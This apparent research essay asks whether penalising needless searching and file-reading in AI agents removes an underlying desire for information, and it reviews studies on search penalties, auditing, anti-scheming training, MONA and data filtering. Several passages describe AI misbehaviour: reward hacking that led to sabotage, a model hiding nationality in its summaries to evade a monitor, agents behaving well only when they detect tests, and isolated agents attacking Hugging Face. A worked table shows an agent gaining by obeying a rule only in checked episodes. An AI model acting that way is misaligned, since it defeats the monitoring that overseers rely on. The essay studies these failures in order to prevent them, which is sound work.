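An adversary that controls the charge and the number of useless files could be very effective. In the model with a desire worth v, regret is highest when the charge is just below v and the folder is full of useless files. As training weakens the desire, the adversary would lower the charge to keep it just below v. If a folder can hold 100 useless files and training keeps regret below 0.01, v has to fall to about 0.0001. A fixed charge of 0.5 could not push v nearly that low, so the adversary largely answers the worry about charges.

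Yet the theorem limits only how much reward the agent loses, not what it wants. On levels where reading doesn't lower reward, an agent with a tiny desire for information can read everything and still stay within that limit.

### Motivations nobody has identified

A penalty for reading useless files addresses a motivation that the trainer already suspects. Ngo's first difficulty was that trainers don't know which unwanted motivations are forming. An adversary that searches for high-regret environments can work without this knowledge, but someone still has to decide what it may change. A trainer who hadn't considered curiosity might not include a penalty for reading among the things it can change.

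Guessing what an agent has learned to pursue is unreliable even in simple games. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape, although both had identified the target equally well in training.

The experimenters also found that the two networks inside the CoinRun agent had learned different things. The critic predicts future reward during training, and the actor selects the agent's actions. The critic gave its highest predictions near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. But when they made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. A trainer who had relied on the critic to identify the agent's goal would have designed a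 penalty for wanting to be near walls.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether knowing how an agent was trained is enough to predict what it will pursue. The study covers agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Trainers could use reliable predictions to decide which distinguishing environments to build before a motivation caused trouble.

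Another approach is to examine the trained model. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models for practice, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. An AI investigator talks to a model, uses various tools and then tries to name the hidden behaviour. Investigators succeeded more often with tools that use only a model's inputs and outputs than with tools that look inside it. Some tools produced accurate guesses that the investigators failed to use well, so better tools alone won't be enough.

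These models are easier to audit than a new one in one important respect, because the researchers know what they planted and can tell when an investigator is right. An investigator who finds nothing in a new model can't tell whether it has no hidden motivation or they missed one. An inconclusive audit can still be useful. If it suggests that a model collects information for no reason, the trainer can test this by offering the model useless files and checking whether it collects them.

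Correcting a failure that someone has already identified and written tests for is now much easier than Ngo expected in 2020. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to correct ten known failures in small language models, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single processor and compared scores.

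For each failure, the agents could see their scores on three to five tests but not the questions. The researchers hid another test from them entirely. They combined the scores so that failing to improve on any one test made the total zero, and rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures on both the visible and hidden tests, and that also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven failures for which human researchers also submitted ideas, the agents' best methods beat the best human ones. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and learn from the results, while the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it.

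Ngo had argued that examples aimed at a particular motivation take much more work than data that can be mass-produced. Here, 74 per cent of the methods used text that the model being trained had written. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 corrected an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets. The corrected version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten failures, and the released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

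So the labour of producing examples is now a weaker reason to think that penalties will fail, but someone still has to decide what to test for. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to work towards when a failure has no tests, either because it is new or because it was too minor in earlier models for anyone to measure. Curiosity isn't among their ten failures. The nearest is power-seeking, which they define as taking harmful or covert steps for a gratuitous advantage, and a useless file is gratuitous in much the same way. Adding curiosity to the list would require several different tests, since methods tuned on a single test didn't generalise.

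Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether their corrections survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This is a large gap for a robustly useful motivation. After a model learns not to read needlessly, it will probably practise thousands of tasks where reading does help, whereas deception may not help in the tasks that follow training against deception. If the later tasks don't penalise reading, they may again strengthen the model's desire to read.

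### Situations too large to stage

Ngo's remaining difficulty was that the most worrying motivations concern large-scale situations, which are the hardest to stage. Matthew Graves and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in their 2020 comments on his draft, because they thought trainers could simulate many such situations and train out the unwanted behaviour.

The model of a desire worth v per file shows why scale matters. Suppose an adversary has reduced v to 0.0001. In a folder of 100 useless files, the agent's desire to read them all is worth 0.01, far less than a right answer. But if the agent could take control of an archive of 10 million files, and its desire didn't fade as it read, the archive would be worth as much as 1,000 right answers. Training on small folders wouldn't reveal this, because the desire would be too weak there to compete with anything else the agent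 wanted.

Graves and Christiano seem to be largely right in the case of information. A trainer can find out whether an agent would neglect its work to read an archive without having a real one. The trainer could show the agent a list of 10 million invented titles and generate a file's contents only when the agent opens it. A few thousand episodes like this would be affordable, and the trainer could deduct reward whenever the agent read files instead of answering its question.

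Some opportunities to act on an unintended motivation are harder to simulate than others. An agent that wanted to control an archive might have to persuade officials, deceive colleagues and wait for months, and the simulation would have to respond convincingly to whatever it did. Simulating many opportunities may not be enough, because the few that a trainer can't simulate are likely to be those with the most at stake.

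Long tasks are also slow to learn from. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each took about 30 minutes to test. They expect some of the harder failures to appear only when agents work for days, and seeing those failures reliably could take many long runs. They worry that alignment research would then progress more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

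The agent must also believe that the simulation is real. If it can tell that an archive is fake, it may leave the archive alone for that reason, and its restraint won't show what it would do with a real one. When Chen and colleagues corrected the early version of Opus 4.8, they tried to guard against this by rejecting methods that made the model more likely to notice that it was being evaluated. A large simulated opportunity is especially likely to make an agent suspicious, since few research agents would expect to be offered a country's archives.

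## What agents learn when information gathering is penalised

Every search by a language-model agent costs money and keeps the user waiting, so developers have a reason to penalise information gathering. In 2025 and 2026, several groups trained agents with a penalty for searching or using other tools. They did this to make the agents cheaper, but their results are also relevant to premise 4, that an agent may learn something narrower from a penalty than its trainers intended.

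### When searching is free

In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to answer questions using a search engine, and rewarded only its final answers. At first the model answered some questions from memory, but by step 50 of training it was searching on almost every question. It also kept searching after it had found enough evidence, and these redundant searches grew to about half of all searches.

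Premise 1 predicts this pattern because unnecessary searches did not reduce reward. However, a habit of searching would look the same as a desire for information. *SearchMaster* (2026) describes a similar change in agents that search for documents and then choose which to open. Over time they opened too many documents, often ones they had already seen.

Larger models may be more prone to search heavily when only right answers are rewarded. In *OTC*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two models this way to answer questions with a search engine. On seven sets of questions, the model with 3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) averaged between 1.6 and 1.9 searches per question, while the one with 7 billion averaged between 3.3 and 4.3.

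### Paying less for answers that took more searches

Wang and colleagues then introduced a charge. An answer that took m searches now earned

correct × cos(πm / (2m + 4)),

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer therefore earned 1 with no searches, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two, 0.59 with three and 0.50 with four.

The models were trained on two question sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and tested on both of these and five others. The table gives the results for the larger model.

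| Questions | Searches, no charge | Searches, with charge | Right answers, no charge | Right answers, with charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (used in training) | 3.28 | 1.04 | 44.9% | 44.6% |
| HotpotQA (used in training) | 3.74 | 1.46 | 38.0% | 38.3% |
| TriviaQA | 3.35 | 1.07 | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PopQA | 3.32 | 1.08 | 42.0% | 42.5% |
| 2Wiki | 4.12 | 1.87 | 32.6% | 36.3% |
| Musique | 4.29 | 1.94 | 13.5% | 15.2% |
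| Bamboogle | 3.64 | 1.83 | 37.5% | 39.1% |

The search penalty cut searches by roughly half to two thirds, with almost no loss of accuracy on the training sets and a small gain on all five new ones. This is good evidence that a model trained to search less can also do so on new questions. The model kept searching less during the tests, when the penalty no longer applied, although it had no indication that the penalty had been removed.

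The penalty may not be the only reason for the model's restraint. Wang and colleagues also changed its instructions, telling it to make every search count and to answer directly if it needed no more knowledge. The new questions resembled the old ones, and the model searched in the same way. A harder test of premise 4 would be to give the model a different way to gather information, such as a folder of files or a person to ask, and see whether it is equally restrained.

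*ToolSciVer* (2026) offers further favourable evidence. Its agent checks scientific claims using tools that extract information from charts and other images. Adding an efficiency reward modelled on *OTC*'s reduced the average number of tool calls from 1.05 to 0.74 and halved the length of the agent's responses. Accuracy rose by 4.2 points on one set of claims and 5.1 on another. The agent made fewer calls even though the test instructions encouraged it to use its tools.

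Results were worse when the tool was a program for running code. In a preliminary experiment on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, Wang and colleagues cut the number of calls from 2.0 to 0.6, but accuracy fell from 26.7 to 20 per cent. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports that the same method consistently lost accuracy in an independent comparison, by 14.2 per cent in one case. That comparison allowed only one call per problem and used a reconstruction of the method because the original code wasn't public.

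### Less searching or better judgement?

An agent can reduce its searches by learning which ones are useful, or by searching less regardless of usefulness. Comparing how often it searches on different kinds of question helps to show which it has learned.

The smaller model seems to have learned to search about once, whatever the question. When Wang and colleagues trained it with the formula above, it averaged between 1.01 and 1.05 searches on each of the seven sets of questions, whether they asked for one fact or required combining several. Its accuracy fell on six of the seven sets, including from 40.3 to 35.5 per cent on Natural Questions.

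The larger model adapted more, making about one search on questions that needed a single fact and nearly two on most sets of questions that needed several. But it still searched about once per question on TriviaQA, where models of this size can answer many questions from memory. It had apparently learned to adjust its searching to the number of facts a question needed, but not to whether those facts were already in its memory.

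Another version of the training encouraged the model to use what it knew. It compared several attempts at each question and recorded n, the fewest searches that had led to a right answer. If n was above zero, a right answer with m searches earned

sin(πm / (m + n)).

When one search was enough, a right answer therefore earned a reward of 1 with one search, 0.87 with two and 0.71 with three. The larger model now made only 0.43 searches per question on TriviaQA, 0.74 on PopQA, which asks about more obscure facts, and 1.22 on Musique, whose questions require several. This looks much more like judging when a search is needed, but the model sometimes searched too little. On Bamboogle it answered 25 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 37.5 per cent without the penalty, though that set has only 64 questions.

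A test of an agent's judgement about when to search should count both unnecessary searches and failures to search. For each step where an agent searched, *Search Wisely* (2025) has it complete the step again from its own knowledge, and counts the search as unnecessary if the two answers match. For steps without a search, it compares the agent's answer with a reference answer and counts a mismatch as a failure to search. An agent that simply searches less will make fewer unnecessary searches but may have more failures to search.

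*To Call or Not to Call* (2026) finds that language models often misjudge whether they need a tool and how much it would help. Simple predictors that read a model's internal activity could guide these decisions better than the model's own judgement, and they improved performance for most of the open-source models tested. So a model's internal activity may contain information about when a tool is useful that the model doesn't act on. Training could therefore improve the model's judgement instead of only suppressing tool use.

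Even good judgement about searching wouldn't prove that an agent had no desire for information. In the earlier model, where an agent values each file at v, its behaviour doesn't reveal that desire if v is smaller than the penalty. Under the cosine formula, the first search reduces the reward for a right answer by 0.13, so an agent that valued a useless search at 0.1 could go through training without making one.

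### Penalties that discourage useful searches

Small differences in how trainers calculate a penalty can change what the agent learns. Wang and colleagues first tried adding the efficiency score to the correctness score instead of multiplying them. The model then earned more reward by making fewer calls, even when its answer was wrong.

Their figures for the smaller model show how this can happen. On Natural Questions, a version trained without search was right 22.6 per cent of the time, and one that searched about once was right 35.5 per cent. If the scores are added, never searching earns 1 + 0.226 = 1.226 on average and searching once earns about 0.866 + 0.355 = 1.221, so training would slightly favour never searching even though the answers are much worse. If the scores are multiplied, never searching earns 0.226 and searching once earns 0.307, because a quick wrong answer earns nothing.

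A fixed penalty for every search can fail in a similar way. When Tang and colleagues tried one, searches fell sharply, accuracy was lower than with no penalty, and training collapsed at around step 250. They concluded that the model had started to avoid searches it needed. They also found that the right number of searches changed as the model learned. It could answer 12.7 per cent of questions without searching at step 100 and 24.3 per cent by step 300, so a rule about which questions need a search would soon be out of date.

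Making the penalty smaller doesn't necessarily help. *Act Wisely* (2026) argues that a harsh penalty stops agents from using tools they need on hard tasks, while a mild one has almost no effect. The mild penalty has so little effect because GRPO, a common training method, makes several attempts at a question and divides the differences between their rewards by the rewards' standard deviation. If four of eight attempts earn 1 and the others earn 0, the standard deviation is 0.5, so a right answer raises an attempt's score by 2, while a penalty of 0.01 lowers it by only 0.02. Luck in getting the answer right then easily hides the effect of the penalty. *Act Wisely* proposes keeping the signals for accuracy and efficiency separate until the last step of the calculation.

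Trainers can also penalise a pattern of behaviour. *SearchMaster* penalises a high ratio of documents opened to searches made, so an agent can still read many documents if it also searches for new ones. The penalty starts at one ratio and rises steadily to its maximum at a higher one. It targets rereading, but an agent could also lower its ratio by making pointless searches. If it has opened ten documents after two searches, three more searches reduce the ratio from 5 to 2.

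### Charging only for what the agent didn't need

Tang and colleagues got better results by tying the charge to need. Their method attempts each question several times with the search engine switched off and several times with it on, and then treats the question in one of three ways:

- If the model succeeds often enough without searching, every search reduces its reward by a fixed amount α.
- If it succeeds only with searching, it pays α for each search beyond the fewest that led to a right answer.
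- If the attempts don't settle the matter, searching is free.

The penalty for searching applies only when the final answer is completely right, so the model can't gain by giving up. It also starts only after the model's accuracy has stopped improving, so the model has time to learn how to search before it learns when not to search.

Averaged over seven sets of questions, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with a search penalty made 0.97 searches per question and answered 48.7 per cent correctly. The most accurate rival method got 49.8 per cent right but made 2.19 searches per question. The penalised model also tended to search more when it needed to. Before this training, and without searching, it answered 55.7 per cent of TriviaQA questions correctly but only 8.8 per cent of those in Musique. After training, it made 0.56 searches per question on TriviaQA and 1.30 on Musique.

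Other methods that account for a question's difficulty have also done well. *AdaTIR* reports 44.4 per cent fewer tool calls on the 2024 mathematics problems, with accuracy up by 6.6 points. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), which tested three models on nine problem sets, reports 18 to 25 per cent fewer calls and scores 7 to 10 per cent higher than under ordinary training.

These penalties come much closer to drawing the distinction Ngo's argument requires, between helpful and unhelpful information gathering. But what the agent learns still depends on how the trainer measures its need for information. If a model usually answers a question correctly from memory, Tang and colleagues' method penalises every search it makes on that question, even one to check a doubtful answer, so the model may learn to skip checks that a careful researcher would want.

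Strauss and colleagues also propose weighing a fixed penalty for each recalled memory against an estimate of the memory's value, but they haven't yet tested this. Their pilot agents trained on ordinary task reward, so the results don't show how agents respond to a penalty.

### A penalty that worked on a new combination

*Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of a penalty generalising as intended. The researchers trained agents on 500 factual questions, for which web search was useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which running code was useful. In each experiment, they added an irrelevant label to every factual question, such as a line that looked like a reference to a web index. They then added the same label to mathematics problems, where a search wouldn't help.

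Many agents searched anyway. They had learned to search partly because of the label, and often still got the mathematics right, so a trainer who checked only the answers could easily miss the problem. The researchers then trained agents with a penalty of 0.5 for each unnecessary tool call, using another language model, GPT-5 Nano, to judge which calls were necessary. The table shows how often agents searched on mathematics problems from DeepMath, which was also the source of the training problems, and from GSM8K, which was new to the agents.

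| Label | Problems | No label, no penalty | Label, no penalty | Label, after training with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index reference | DeepMath | 2.7% | 22.6% | 0.0% |
| Web-index reference | GSM8K | 0.9% | 40.1% | 0.2% |
| Reference tag | DeepMath | 1.8% | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| Reference tag | GSM8K | 1.2% | 21.3% | 0.1% |
| Instruction on answer format | DeepMath | 1.7% | 23.4% | 0.0% |
| Instruction on answer format | GSM8K | 0.0% | 9.5% | 0.3% |

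The penalty removed the habit on mathematics problems with these labels, a combination that never appeared in the training data. The penalty did not reduce accuracy, which rose from 83.0 to 92.8 per cent on GSM8K problems with the web-index label.

This result counts against a strong form of premise 4, in which a penalty teaches an agent to avoid only the exact situations it covered. However, the agents could have learned a simple rule, such as never searching on mathematics problems, which they had seen in training without the labels. That rule would produce the same low search rates without teaching them to recognise a useless search about history or medicine.

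The experiment also shows how easily irrelevant features can influence whether an agent gathers information. Yang and colleagues found this effect only with search, the tool the agents had learned to use well. Labels suggesting code didn't make the agents run unnecessary code, and accuracy on mathematics hardly improved during training, while accuracy on factual questions rose. The effect also depended on the label's meaning. On factual questions, labels suggesting search raised unnecessary searches by up to 39.2 points, compared with at most 3.5 for labels suggesting code.

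If a label can make an agent search when it shouldn't, an agent could presumably also learn to hold back from searching only when a similar cue is present. A phrase suggesting that somebody will read the logs might be especially effective, since being watched is a plausible reason to hold back.

### Questions that nobody can answer

On some questions, searching makes an agent's answers worse, which discourages needless searches even without an explicit penalty. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), Xie, Gopinath and colleagues tested nine language models on answerable questions and unanswerable ones, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. The right response to an unanswerable question was to say that the answer was unknown or that the question needed correcting.

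Access to search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 per cent, but lowered the share of right responses on the unanswerable ones from 54.7 to 47.7 per cent. As o4-mini was allowed more searches, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven, while its performance on unanswerable ones kept getting worse.

Good's theorem doesn't apply here, because these models mishandle what they find. Most documents describe what people know rather than what they don't, so a search for an unknown fact tends to return pages that seem relevant. Models responded correctly to only 16 to 20 per cent of unanswerable questions when all the pages they found seemed to support an answer, and to 89 to 99 per cent when all the pages suggested that the question had no answer.

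A trainer could use such questions to penalise needless searches by marking down invented answers. But a model could avoid the penalty by continuing to search and judging the results better. Xie and colleagues didn't train any models, but adding examples of how to decline a question to the instructions raised correct responses to unanswerable questions from 50.2 to 63.4 per cent for six of the models, and lowered accuracy on answerable ones from 71.4 to 69.6 per cent.

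The models' restraint also depended on the earlier questions in the conversation. GPT-4o-mini became less willing to say that it couldn't answer a question after several answerable ones, but did slightly better than before after several unanswerable ones. An agent that seems restrained in a test full of unanswerable questions may therefore be less restrained in ordinary use.

### Using private information appropriately

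Other training environments concern privacy. The agent already has the information, but using it in the wrong place lowers its reward. Researchers often describe this in terms of contextual integrity, the idea that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. For example, an assistant that books a hotel may pass on the guest's arrival date, but not a medical diagnosis it saw in the guest's email.

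Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models on about 700 invented tasks of this kind. A response earned more reward for including details the task required and less for including details it should have kept private. The training substantially reduced inappropriate disclosures while maintaining task performance. The improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, a separate test of whether assistants leak private information when they act on a user's behalf.

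This result is also favourable, because the models applied what they had learned to situations that other researchers had designed. But the penalty applied to disclosure, and the model already had the private details. It could read and remember everything and still earn full reward, as long as it kept the details out of its response. Such training can therefore make an agent discreet without making it less interested in private information.

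A trainer who wanted to discourage unnecessary reading would have to put the private details in a separate file and penalise the agent for opening it. This would also protect people from a risk that remains when only disclosure is penalised. A discreet agent that has read a medical file could still reveal the contents by mistake or be tricked into it, which can't happen if the agent never opens the file.

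### Holding back only where there is a penalty

Conditional suppression can earn an agent more than always following a rule or always ignoring it. In the earlier example, a right answer earned 10, and reading a file raised the agent's expected reward from 6 to 8. Suppose the trainer forbids opening this file, checks the logs in one episode out of five, and deducts 15 if they show that the agent opened it. Suppose also that the agent can tell which episodes the trainer will check.

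| Agent | Reward when checked | Reward when unchecked | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reads the file | −7 | 8 | 5.0 |
| Never reads the file | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Reads it only when unchecked | 6 | 8 | 7.6 |

The penalty is large enough to make obedience better than always reading. But the agent that reads only in unchecked episodes does better than both, and raising the penalty to 150 wouldn't change its reward. It doesn't need to be very good at recognising checks. Each one it misses lowers its reward by 13, so if it misses a share e of them, its average reward is 7.6 − 2.6e. It still does better than the obedient agent when it misses six checks in ten, provided it never mistakes an unchecked episode for a checked one.

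A trainer can remove this advantage by checking every episode, or by making the checks impossible to recognise. If the trainer checks every episode, the obedient agent and the conditional one both earn 6. Training then neither favours nor penalises conditional suppression, and the two agents may act differently once the checks stop. Whether training produces the obedient agent or the conditional one depends on how the network generalises, which only experiments can determine.

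Two prominent experiments concern other kinds of misbehaviour. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training process. The model learned to cheat, and also began to misbehave in ways the training hadn't targeted, including attempting sabotage. After safety training with prompts that resembled ordinary chat, it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved on agentic tasks, in which it used tools over several steps.

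This is close to what premise 4 predicts, since the correction worked mainly in situations like those used for it. The model may have learned one way of behaving in conversation and another when using tools, without deliberately hiding anything, because the safety training did little to connect the two. The study also found that safety training on a wider variety of situations was effective, which is good news for trainers who rely on penalties. Preventing the cheating worked too, as did inoculation prompting, which changes the instructions the model sees during training.

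In the other experiment, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid covert actions such as lying about their work or secretly breaking rules (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). Besides using penalties, the training taught the models to read and reason about a set of written principles before acting. In tests that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

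These are large reductions across many kinds of situation, and they count in favour of explaining prohibitions to models during training. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers varied this awareness, they found that the more aware the models were, the fewer covert actions they took. Some of the improvement may therefore depend on the models recognising tests. If they can tell when a task is real, the low rates measured in tests will understate how often they act covertly in use.

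## Ways to avoid relying on penalties

An agent trained with penalties still gains from information whenever it can get that information without incurring a penalty. Trainers can instead stop rewarding the agent for the information, keep it out of reach, influence why the agent wants it, or let the agent have it where this does no harm.

### Giving no credit for the information

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) consider agents that could earn more by interfering with something they should leave alone. They call this delicate state, meaning a part of the environment that is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as a user's political beliefs. Ordinary training scores an action by the reward that follows from all its effects. A path-specific objective scores action a by

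E[R(a, Z(ā))],

where R is the reward and Z(ā) is the delicate state as it would have been if the agent had taken a default action ā. The agent gets credit for everything else the action does, but none for what it does to the delicate state.

In the paper's example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1, because the ice cream melts. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking that path, and the agent can push them into the river beside it. The path-specific objective calculates every reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing them gains nothing. The last column of the table shows what each agent would earn if the designers had thought to subtract 11 for pushing.

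| Agent | What it does | Average reward | With pushing penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pushes the person in and takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10 per cent chance of a random action at each step | Takes the long way unless the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The third agent sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then takes the shorter route. So the method lets an agent benefit from a change but gives it no reason to cause one.

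A trainer could treat what the research agent learns from a personnel file as delicate state, by running a copy of the agent without the file and scoring the copy's answer instead. Opening the file from the earlier example, which was right 80 per cent of the time, would then earn 6 instead of 8, the same as leaving it closed, so training would no longer strengthen the habit of opening such files.

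This avoids the problem in premise 3, because the trainer doesn't need a situation in which reading lowers reward. It also removes the reason premise 1 gives for expecting a desire for these files to form. But it can't remove a desire the agent already has, since reading and not reading now earn the same reward. The trainer therefore has to use it from the start. It also gives up the 2 points the file was worth. That may be acceptable for personnel files, but applying it to the whole archive would defeat the purpose of a research agent.

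Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated system that recommends articles, treating users' preferences as delicate. Three versions of the method slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to training time. Preferences still drifted because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences. Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if it is unlikely to do harm by accident.

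Trainers also need a causal model of the environment, and they usually can't measure these effects by experiment outside a simulation. If an agent trained this way still sought out personnel files, the trainer may have left another route open, such as a report that quotes the files, or the desire may have come from earlier training text.

### Approving each step in advance

In ordinary training, opening a file can earn credit for a reward that arrives many steps later. Researchers at Google DeepMind propose cutting this link. Their method, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe in *MONA*, trains the agent to choose each action to maximise

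rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's approval. The overseer judges how useful the action will be later, but doesn't wait to see what happens. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, because the training looks one step ahead and the overseer looks further. Using the causal-diagram criterion, the researchers prove that the agent has an incentive to influence its immediate situation, reward and approval, but not later states or rewards.

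An overseer might approve of the research agent opening a file on treaties to answer a question about treaties, but not of it opening a spare folder once it has the answer. The agent then does better by submitting its answer than by opening the folder. This challenges premise 3, because the two motivations can now be told apart at any step where an agent could read needlessly. The approach works only if the overseer can tell which reading is needless.

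One test concerned information that an agent wasn't supposed to use. A language model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan using only the rewritten version. A monitor deducted reward for any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, whereas the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time.

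With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. For a teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it reported a very low ratio of debt to income when she was Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when she was English. The monitor detected almost none of this. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, the model's score fell sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality.

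The model trained with MONA received the same rewards, but the reward for the final decision didn't affect how it learned to write the summary. Changing the nationalities made no difference to its score, which was about the best possible without using them.

The penalty failed to stop the ordinary model using the information, but it may not have taught the model to conceal it, so this is a less clear case of premise 4 than it looks. In one experiment the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid it. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

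MONA's main drawback is that the agent learns only strategies that make sense to its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably not have taught it that move. Similarly, a research agent might not open a file because its overseer wrongly thought the file was irrelevant. The researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first.

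If a trainer tried to improve the overseer's judgement by checking which files led to right answers, the problem would return. When the researchers based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the model went back to hiding nationality in its tone.

The agent can also earn approval by misleading the overseer in a single step, for example by inventing a reason to open a file. And it may already have motives that this training doesn't encourage. In 2020, Ngo himself argued against relying on short-sighted training, partly because an agent could still learn to pursue long-term aims. If an agent trained with MONA collected files that its overseer had never approved of and that were useful only much later, it would show that his concern was justified.

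### Limiting what an agent can reach or was taught

Trainers can also withhold information instead of trying to change the agent's motives, so none of the four premises applies. The agent then loses the value of that information, which is 2 per question for the 80 per cent file and nothing for a useless one. Trainers have to decide which files to withhold before they know what the agent will need.

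In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested limiting what a model learns in the first place. They removed documents on biology that might help someone make a weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

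Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the excluded subjects, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. The effect withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on those subjects, whereas a few hundred steps can usually undo safeguards that developers add after a model has learned something.

This suggests that a developer can remove a narrow subject without losing much usefulness. But these models were less capable than others of their size, and standard tests may miss some effects of removing so many documents. A research agent that had to answer questions about the filtered subjects would lose more.

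Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using what it reads later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well. Filtering may even make a desire for information more likely to form, because an agent that knows less gains more from looking things up. A developer would also have to limit the agent's access to files and search engines. To keep more of the model's usefulness, O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting it to a restricted database only when it is working for trusted users.

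A developer might instead try to filter out curiosity itself by removing descriptions of curious people. This would probably fail, because curiosity is much more like a general tendency than a precise fact. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text.

Limiting an agent's access to information fails if the agent can get around the limits. This is a practical concern, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated. The more strongly an agent is motivated to get the information, the more effort it will put into getting around the limits.

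### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

A research agent needs to read, so its trainer may prefer to keep rewarding useful reading and influence what else the agent learns from the reward. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) describe a way to do this in *Inoculation Prompting*. When training examples show a model doing something useful and something unwanted together, the trainer adds an instruction that requests the unwanted part, trains the model on the examples, and then removes the instruction.

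In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on mathematics answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would learn both habits. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary requests in English, but still often used capitals.

In another, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without an added instruction, the trained model answered in Spanish about 60 per cent of the time and in French about 40 per cent. When the researchers added the instruction to the Spanish half only, the model reliably answered in French.

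Their explanation is that the instruction makes the examples less surprising. A model told to speak Spanish is already likely to produce Spanish, so less change to its general behaviour is needed during training. The instruction only works if it describes the trait, which supports this explanation. For example, training a model to write insecure code can make it express hostile views on unrelated subjects. An instruction saying that the model's code often contained subtle errors greatly reduced this effect, but a very similar one that didn't mention errors had no such benefit.

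For the research agent, the instruction might be to open every file whether or not it helps. Tan and colleagues didn't test information gathering, but the earlier toy model suggests that the agent would hardly learn to judge files under this instruction. In that model, the probability of opening a file was σ(wu + b), where w is the weight given to usefulness and b is the general inclination to open files. Suppose w and b start at 0 and the instruction adds 5 to wu + b. The agent then opens more than 99 per cent of files from the start, so each rewarded opening raises b by only about a 75th as much as it would without the instruction. The trainer wants that, but w also rises by only about a 75th as much.

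Opening a useful file can express both good judgement and a general urge to read, which are harder to tell apart than language and capital letters. A large network may separate the judgement from the urge better than a model with two numbers can. Even so, the instruction about Spanish also made GPT-4.1 worse at learning to use capitals, though this didn't happen with the smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

Inoculation doesn't erase the trait. Tan and colleagues found that other instructions could bring it back fairly easily, and they suggest the model may learn to show it only when a certain cue is present. This is very close to conditional suppression, except that the trainer chooses the cue. The method therefore makes use of premise 4. It avoids the problems in premises 2 and 3 because it doesn't need situations in which reading lowers reward, and it weakens premise 1 by letting a behaviour earn reward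 without becoming a general motive.

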